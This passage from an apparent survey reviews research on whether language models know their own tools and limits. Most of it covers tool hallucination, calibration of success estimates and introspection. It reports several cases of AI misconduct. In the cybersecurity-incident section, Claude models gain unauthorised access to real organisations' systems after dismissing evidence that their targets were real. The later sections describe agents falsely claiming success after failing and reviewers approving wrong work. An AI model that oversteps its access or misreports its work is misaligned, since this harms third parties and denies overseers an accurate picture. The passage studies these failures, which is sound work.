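| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no-tool test | Hallucination, distractor test | Score on tool tasks |
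|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase. However, the reasoning copy also learned the tool tasks much better, so the training may simply have changed it more. The researchers saved copies throughout training, so they could have run a fairer test by comparing the two versions at the same score on tool tasks.

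Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also steadily raised both hallucination rates, so the effect isn't just a habit of calling tools. The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the 8-billion-parameter version's rate in the distractor test from 36 to 57 percent. Rates also rose in the other three comparisons (the same model without tools, and a 32-billion-parameter version in both tests), but by only 4 to 12 responses out of 296.

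In several other model families, the reasoning version hallucinated more than the ordinary one, but the differences between families were larger. In the no-tool test, the hallucination rate was 1 percent for the ordinary version of Kimi K2 and 4.4 percent for the reasoning version. For DeepSeek's largest model, the rates were 10.8 and 17.6 percent. Both reasoning versions still hallucinated far less than the original Qwen2.5-7B.

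To explain the effect, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests that needed tools. They propose that training for reasoning disrupts how a model represents requests that need tools. Results in their appendix make this less convincing. The copy trained on tool tasks hallucinated in at least 90 percent of cases, even though its similarity fell only to about 0.87 in the early layers, and by about the same amount for both kinds of question. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a full causal explanation.

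Telling the model not to use tools it wasn't given barely reduced hallucination. Preference training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse responses, reduced it considerably but also lowered the model's score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but testing two remedies on one small model isn't enough to establish that.

A harness can also deal with invented calls directly, because it has the exact list of tools. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that repeats the list at every step, checks each name before running a call, and responds to a wrong name by listing the valid ones. About 5 percent of the training examples showed a model recovering from such a mistake. Together with further training, these measures cut invented calls from about 8 percent to under 1 percent.

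### Offering actions that no tool supports

Checking tool calls doesn't catch false promises that a model makes in prose. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting errors in the answers that models write after a tool has run. One category, "Missing Tool", covers answers that claim or offer an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table.

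The researchers created most of these cases by having a model add a false offer to a correct answer. To see which errors occur naturally, they also had four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters write 9,163 answers. Automated judges found errors in 2,155 of them. Missing Tool errors made up 23 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all answers. This figure is uncertain because, by the researchers' description, the judges saw the question, the tool's output and the answer, but not the list of tools, so they had to guess what the model could do.

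Detecting these errors is hard without special training. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 59 out of 100 at identifying answers with a Missing Tool error, while Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, scored 95 after training on ToolHACE. But the training and test examples came from the same process, which can leave patterns that a detector learns to recognise. In an early version of the dataset, 99 percent of the Missing Tool examples ended with a question starting "Would you like". The researchers removed that pattern, but subtler ones may remain.

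Larger commercial models also offer to do things they can't, at least when nobody has told them what they can do. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, gave eight models roles such as the assistant in a bar or a library, without saying what they could do, and then presented an injury or a dispute. A response counted as a hallucination if the model claimed or offered an action it couldn't take, such as calling the police. Each scenario had one version in which one person described what had happened and another in which the people involved spoke to each other in front of the model. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations in 100 sessions for four of the models.

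| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, one speaker | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar, several speakers | 99 | 100 | 61 | 98 |
| Library, one speaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Library, several speakers | 92 | 100 | 31 | 33 |
| Violence between partners, one speaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence between partners, several speakers | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is for the more severe of two such scenarios. Lee suggests that rates were low there because developers have trained models to handle domestic violence, for instance by giving a crisis line number, but not fights in bars. Another possibility is that a bar's assistant seems more likely to have a way of alerting staff. A real one might, and the prompt didn't rule it out.

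The experiment therefore shows what models assume when the context doesn't describe their abilities, not whether they ignore a list of tools. Lee recommends that developers state the limits of the role, but none of the 17 scenarios did so, and the benefit remains untested. Each rate comes from repeating one scenario 100 times, so Claude's 99 percent may not apply to other bar disputes.

### Denied tools and broken tools

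Models seem to deny tools they have much less often than they claim tools they lack. When every tool was present, the models tested by Treviño and colleagues failed to recognise this in at most 6 percent of tasks. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, looked for denials after a tool had failed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool that never returned a usable result. In the 688 tasks where the tool's description covered the requested value, the model blamed a made-up rule or a missing ability in at most 1.7 percent of responses. The harness forced the model to call the tool first, so the test can't show how often a model would deny having a tool it hadn't tried.

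Trusting the broken tool was far more common, but the rate depended on whether the tool reported its failure. The table shows the share of false responses when the prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's result.

| What the tool returned | False responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0% |
| "Success", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
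| "Success", with unreadable text as the value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

Some of these responses contained an invented value, while others repeated the unreadable text as if it were the answer. The model made the most mistakes when something else appeared where the value should have been.

The researchers then added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. False responses fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent overall, so the model could recognise most of the failures once it had to check for them. But every tool in the benchmark failed, so it has the same weakness as the tool awareness score. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would score perfectly, and the results don't show whether the instruction also leads the model to reject good data.

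### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A model can be wrong about what it is connected to even when its tools work as described. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and examines what the models believed.

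The context in these exercises was wrong, so the models had to work out the truth from what they observed. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic compared how these two models interpreted evidence during the exercise with how fresh copies interpreted the same evidence one piece at a time.

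| Evidence judged to be from real systems | During the exercise | By fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies answered a direct question and had not read that there was no internet access. A model that has read this should need more evidence, but the instruction should matter less as evidence builds up. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds are about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The actual signs were not independent, since a detailed simulation could produce many of them at once. Still, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing which explanation was right.

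The model's stated view also changed with its context. Anthropic replayed the exercise up to many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on a plan, it said they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The rate later dropped to near zero, then jumped to about 40 percent after a context compaction, although the model was connected to real systems throughout.

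These answers may not fully reflect what the model had worked out. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question was presented as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up text.

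The research model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests before concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It reached the same conclusion in 75 percent of replays. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it stopped, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its behaviour barely changed when Anthropic added more evidence that the company was real, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from 69 to 23 percent. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also mistook outside systems for part of the exercise, after trying eight times to end the task with a command that didn't work.

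In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The result therefore can't show whether they would recognise the real internet, and a model that mistakes it for a simulation may cause harm it would otherwise avoid.

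A plain statement corrected Mythos 5 more reliably than evidence did. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan in every replay, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Nobody could have added that line during the actual exercise, because the people running it also thought the model was offline.

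## How well models predict their own success and errors

An agent can know exactly which tools it has and still misjudge whether it can complete a task with them. When it estimates its chance of fixing a bug, for example, it must also consider whether it will understand the bug and notice a mistake in its own fix. Researchers can score these estimates fairly easily on coding tasks, because the finished work either passes a set of tests or fails it.

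### Estimates before the task

Barkan and colleagues collected the simplest kind of advance estimate. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families each of the 1,140 short Python programming tasks in BigCodeBench and asked how likely the model was to solve it in a single attempt. Separately, they had each model write the code and ran the tests. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", which should have encouraged caution.

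All the models overestimated their success rates, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. In a follow-up in which the models could accept or decline paid tasks, they all remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

The researchers expected more capable models to predict their own success better, but this held only within the Claude family. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before it, and discrimination also appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

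The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for the experiment's reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so that the models couldn't solve the task before estimating. This limits what the results show. People mostly use these models with reasoning on, and the prompt asked for only a percentage, so the models couldn't consider what might go wrong before answering. They also had to solve the tasks without reasoning. A model whose estimates reflect how well it performs with reasoning will look overconfident when tested without it.

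*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) describes a prompt that asks the model GPT-OSS-120B for its chance of solving a mathematics problem, tells it not to work out any intermediate steps, and caps the response at 256 tokens. This method relies on the model following the instruction, and 256 tokens can be enough to solve an easy problem before giving an estimate. Longer tasks avoid this difficulty because an agent can't repair a large program in its reasoning before it has read the files.

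### Rating a skill and rating an answer

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can judge how good they are at a whole type of task. They had four models predict yes-or-no outcomes for cases in 31 datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a flight was late. They also described each task to the models and asked them to rate their skill at it, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.

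For GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, these ratings were barely or not at all related to how well the model did. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its performance, but for all four models a better guide was a simple statistic, the spread of the model's predictions across the rows of a dataset. For GPT-4o, this spread accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in performance between datasets. A model that gives nearly every patient the same probability of diabetes probably can't tell who has it, and a user can see this without knowing any of the outcomes.

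The researchers also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, and performance varied so much within each subject that a general rating could hardly have been accurate. For GPT-4o mini, only 19 percent of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same data. Even if a model correctly judged that it was good with medical records, that judgment would be a poor guide to whether it could predict a particular diagnosis.

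The models' answers to single rows were more useful. Ren and colleagues treated an answer as confident if its probability was close to 0 or 1. The probabilities were badly calibrated, with a typical calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, but on many tasks the confident answers were more often right. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and was highest on tasks the model did well. On those tasks, a user could improve accuracy by discarding the least confident answers. These probabilities come from the answer's tokens, so they can contain information about the answer's reliability that the model's description of its own skill lacks.

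### Estimates during the task

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its estimates of its chance of success should improve. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. The agents had to give an estimate after every call and again after submitting the repair. The instructions said the test was about the accuracy of these estimates and not about the repairs.

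The researchers tested ten model settings, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than after the first call in four of the ten settings: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

Models that reasoned did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected these models' training to help them notice mistakes. In the most direct comparison, GPT-5.1's discrimination improved step by step when it ran without reasoning but not when it ran at medium reasoning effort. That comparison covers only one model, and the two Claude models that reasoned had a budget of just 4,096 tokens, so the result may not hold for current models that reason for much longer.

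For the Sonnet models, discrimination rose early in the work and later fell below its starting value, while overconfidence grew. Discrimination rose and then fell because the models gained confidence quickly in the repairs that would succeed and slowly in the ones that would fail.

| Repair | Outcome | First estimate | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 60% | 85% | 90% |
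| B | success | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| C | failure | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| D | failure | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| Average estimate | | 62.5% | 76% | 92.5% |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Early on, the estimates for the two successes, A and B, rise above those for the two failures, C and D. But the estimates for A and B soon approach 100 percent and have little room to rise, so those for C and D catch up. An agent's estimate can rise during a failing repair because the agent still sees signs of progress, such as finding the right file or passing a test it wrote itself, and doesn't see the tests that will decide the outcome.

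The scoring method may add to the fall. When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so the AUROC at late steps compares final estimates for finished repairs with estimates that are still changing. Several Sonnet models did regain some ability to tell successful repairs from failed ones when they reviewed the repair they had submitted.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

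An AUROC above 0.5 could mean that an agent recognises hard tasks or that it notices when an attempt is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two repairs to the web framework Django. The same agent tried each repair ten times and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gave every attempt the success rate of its task, 90 or 10 percent, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. For attempts at the same repair, its AUROC would be 0.5, because they would all get the same estimate.

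In the benchmarks examined in one study, over 99.93 percent of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different models. Among attempts by one model at the same task, predictions made early in a run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance, and predictions made later did better. The study tested outside predictors and probes, not the agents' stated estimates. But Barkan and colleagues scored one attempt per task, so their results can't show whether the agents noticed anything beyond the task's difficulty.

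Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, made this comparison for an agent's own estimates. He trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state with each action its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The main part of the reward for these estimates was

reward = 1 − (*c* − *o*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, and it makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance is 30 percent, an agent that states 30 percent earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 90 percent earns 0.43.

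In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could identify which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task, although its predictions showed some early signal in TextWorld, a set of text-based games.

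Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs from three environments, where the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. The model's apparent foresight may therefore partly reflect how long a run has gone on.

Stated confidence may also leave out information that the model has computed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that an agent's activations were a far more reliable signal of success than the text it wrote.

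### The same repairs before, during and after the work

The studies so far use different tasks and models, so estimates made at different times are hard to compare. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates at every stage for the same 100 repairs. The table gives the average estimate in percent, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
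| Before the work | 70 (0.62) | 99 (0.53) | 64 (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 (0.53) | 87 (0.49) | 58 (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63 (0.51) | 80 (0.64) | 37 (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47 (0.53) | 67 (0.64) | 17 (0.52) |
| Review of the finished repair | 73 (0.58) | 77 (0.51) | 61 (0.55) |
| Review, told to look for bugs | 61 (0.55) | 62 (0.57) | 47 (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its finished repairs, it estimated on average a 73 percent chance that they were correct, but only 35 percent were. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed repairs were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of those for successful repairs were below 30 percent.

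All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better in early estimates than in ordinary reviews, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). If timing made no difference, three independent models would all score higher on the early estimate one time in eight by chance.

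Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After seeing tidy code, the copy of the model reviewing the patch estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed.

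Confidence fell during 97 percent of Claude's repairs and 71 percent of GPT's. The drop didn't help identify failures, because it was about as large when repairs succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points).

In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. Different models and harder tasks may explain some of the difference, but the way the researchers asked for estimates may also have contributed. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent judged its own work and could see its previous estimates. Kaddour and colleagues showed the partial record to a separate copy and told it to consider, among other things, whether there were signs of confusion. A copy in that position can easily mistake an unfinished repair for a failing one. Claude's average estimate rose from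 17 percent to 61 percent once the repair was finished, which suggests that the estimates depended heavily on how complete the work looked.

### Telling a model to look for bugs

An ordinary model reviewer tends to list what is right with a repair, so Kaddour and colleagues told another copy of the model to look for problems before estimating whether the repair would work. One repair to the book catalogue Open Library added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct. The copy looking for bugs followed the code further, correctly found that another function would still leave the field out, and gave the repair a 25 percent chance.

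On average, this instruction produced the best-calibrated reviews for all three models, though the models still overestimated success by 20 to 40 points. When most repairs fail, lowering all estimates equally improves calibration, so the researchers checked whether the instruction lowered them more for failed repairs than for successful ones.

| Average fall in the estimate | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
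|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates became more pessimistic for everything, and a developer can get the same effect for less money by correcting the estimates with past results. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, but with so few successful repairs, neither difference is statistically significant. Looking for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per repair compared with $0.23.

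Bias towards its own work can't explain a model's overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74 percent chance of success for its own repairs and 51 percent for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72 percent for its own and 91 percent for GPT's. Both models overestimated the success of each other's repairs as well as their own.

Asking several models for a forecast doesn't solve the problem either. In 87 percent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

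### Scores that agents give their own work

Some tasks allow partial success, so an agent can report how well it did instead of whether it succeeded. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rate their work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks, then compared the ratings with the percentage of hidden tests each program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points. Both models' ratings were often near 80 and had little relation to how well they had done on each program.

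In a later experiment with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

The researchers changed the question between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which may explain some of the apparent reversal. The older models had to print a score before they stopped working, based on their "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. The newer models received a separate message after they had finished, asking how well they had done. A model might treat that message as a sign that something was wrong and give itself a lower score.

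Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Sol answered the same separate question and still overrated itself. But timing could affect Claude models more than GPT models. Having Opus 5 print a score before it stops would help separate the effect of the question from the effect of the model.

The models' results suggest a simpler explanation, that Opus 5 may have become much better at the task without becoming much better at judging its work. Opus 4.8 passed 65 percent of the tests on average, and Opus 5 passed about 97 percent. A constant self-estimate of 85 would therefore be 20 points too high for Opus 4.8 and 12 points too low for Opus 5. Opus 5 estimated its score at 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. When Opus 5 and Sol tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both recognised that the work had gone badly, but they estimated their scores at around 70 when the true scores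 were 7 and 14.5.

### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks, including predicting American football results and Oscar winners. In three of the studies, participants estimated their number of correct answers before and after the task. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each of these, and each chatbot did the task 30 or 100 times. The table shows how far the average participant's estimate was from the true number, before and after.

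| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 20 sketches | 3.0 → 2.4 | 1.5 → 3.7 | 9.1 → 13.5 | not tested | not tested |
| 22 trivia questions | 3.5 → 3.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| 30 questions about a university | 4.8 → 4.3 | 6.4 → 6.6 | 1.6 → 3.6 | 1.1 → 1.5 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

The chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Across the five studies, the chatbots' errors were smaller than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in four and larger in seven.

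In the most striking result, Gemini predicted that it would name 10 of the 20 sketches, named fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had named 14. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary published by Carnegie Mellon University, gives this example and reports that only the people adjusted their expectations after the task.

The table only partly supports the summary. Claude Haiku's estimates improved after the task in both studies that included it, and Claude Sonnet's improved on the trivia questions. People's estimates did not improve on those questions. They expected 11.2 correct answers and got 11.5, but afterwards estimated 9.7, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing. ChatGPT and Gemini fit the summary, since their estimates never improved significantly after a task and usually got worse.

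Average errors also have different causes in people and chatbots. On the trivia questions, people's estimates were almost exactly right as a group, but the average person was off by 3.5 questions because some guessed far too high and others far too low. Repeated runs of one model vary much less, so their errors are mostly in the same direction. Sonnet's estimates were about two questions too low on average, which accounts for nearly all of its error. A single Sonnet estimate was therefore more accurate on average than a single person's, even though people were less biased as a group.

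Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could measure discrimination. People had an AUROC of 0.79 on the sketches, slightly above ChatGPT's 0.76 and Gemini's 0.74. On the trivia questions, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the chatbots ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet. However, the trivia questions were unusually obscure, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in a season.

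This evidence doesn't show how programmers would compare with coding agents. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline for the repairs, because paying people to do hundreds of long coding tasks would have cost far more than paying them to play a trivia game.

### False claims of success and newer models

In ordinary use, agents seldom give a probability of success. They finish by saying whether the work is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In the parts of the benchmark where only the agent could act, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of their failed runs. In the telecom part, where the simulated customer also had to carry out steps, the rate was 3 percent, possibly because the customer could see whether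 the problem was fixed and tell the agent.

Other language models were poor at catching these false claims. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts and the full task description, and none had an AUROC above 0.65. The judges tended to trust a confident closing message. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on the same benchmark, so the transcripts contained signs of failure that the judges didn't use. The detector needed labelled runs of the same kind for training, which a user with a new type of task won't have.

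Newer models make such claims too. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of work normally done by senior engineers, reports that in November 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52 percent of its attempts. One task was to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus repaired more labels than Claude Sonnet, but it said it had fixed the labelling while known problems remained, and it failed the task. Across the benchmark, Sonnet did better than Opus mostly because it was more careful about what it claimed.

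*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested recent models as reviewers of coding work, with about 1,090 verdicts from each. Reviewing isn't the same as forecasting one's own success, but an agent that can't recognise wrong work will struggle to know when its own is wrong. The last column converts the accept-or-reject verdicts into an AUROC, using

AUROC = (1 + share of correct work accepted − share of wrong work accepted)/2.

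| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.51 |

The Claude models approved nearly everything, while GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half. Astra rejected 60 percent of the wrong work and 58 percent of the correct work, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a particular piece of work was correct. It would still look like the better judge to anyone who measured only overconfidence.

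## Whether self-estimates rest on knowledge of the particular model

A model can estimate its own success fairly well knowing only which tasks are hard for AI systems in general. Such estimates go wrong where the model differs from other systems. For example, Kimi K2 used far more tokens than GPT-5 on the same software repairs, so a forecast of token use based on a typical agent must be wrong for at least one of them.

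An accurate estimate is not enough to show self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its own internal state should report on that state better than another model given the same information. Researchers can test this by checking whether other models predict the target model's behaviour as well as it does. They can also change the question from "how often would you do this?" to "how often would a capable AI agent do this?" If answers to the general question predict the model's behaviour just as well, its answers about itself give no evidence of knowledge specific to that model.

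### Nine tests of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied these controls to nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model both with and without reasoning.

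Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behavior under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, the model answers exam questions in many subjects, and a user then insists that another answer is right. The rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0 when asked about itself because it predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer.

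The table shows the average correlation with the target model's behaviour.

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the two questions did about equally well. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their errors, so it isn't directly comparable. A fairer test compares how well a single model's answers fit its own behaviour and that of other models. They fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better.

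Models also made poor use of their own records. When the researchers showed a model its measured rates under other conditions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be calculated without asking the target model anything.

Models given only a description made more favorable predictions when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. They predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves in the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, and higher scores for themselves on exam questions. The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

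### How far the results carry over to resource limits

None of the nine evaluations concerned tokens, time or context windows. The closest was Capability, in which models predicted their accuracy in different exam subjects. When the models could see the questions, the correlation was 0.43 when they predicted their own accuracy and 0.40 when they predicted the accuracy of AI agents in general.

Failing to find self-knowledge on this test means little, because there was hardly any to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it with

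self-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 98 percent of *c*, the share is about 0.04, which is roughly what they found for Capability. Models mostly agree on which subjects are hard. For a test of whether customer service agents break company policy, the share was about 0.97, and models' predictions about themselves still reached only 0.11. That is stronger evidence of missing self-knowledge, but it rests on seven conditions per model, and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

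Results may differ for resources. A correlation ignores any constant difference between models, so Kimi K2 could correctly predict that it uses more tokens than most agents and still score 0 if it couldn't predict which repairs would take the most. Safety training may also lead models to deny harmful behaviour, but it gives them no obvious reason to deny using many tokens. Denial can't explain all the poor results, though, since models given only a description did almost as badly at predicting their exam accuracy, with a correlation of 0.06. The wording test on time also found little self-specific knowledge, since the forecasts for "you" and for "a frontier AI agent" were nearly the same.

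In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 percent. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. But these two figures are weak support, because Llama answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well as either model.

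The study's other results are more informative. When both models could see Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. A small model trained on the records of eight models also predicted each one's correctness better than a copy trained on that model's record alone, with an average gain of 0.04 in AUROC. This suggests that correctness does not depend mainly on each model's peculiarities, since the other seven records would then have helped little.

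### Models trained to predict themselves

The best evidence that a model can know something about itself comes from models trained to do so. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about the answers they would give to other prompts. For example, a model was asked what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

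Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. As a control, they trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
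|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

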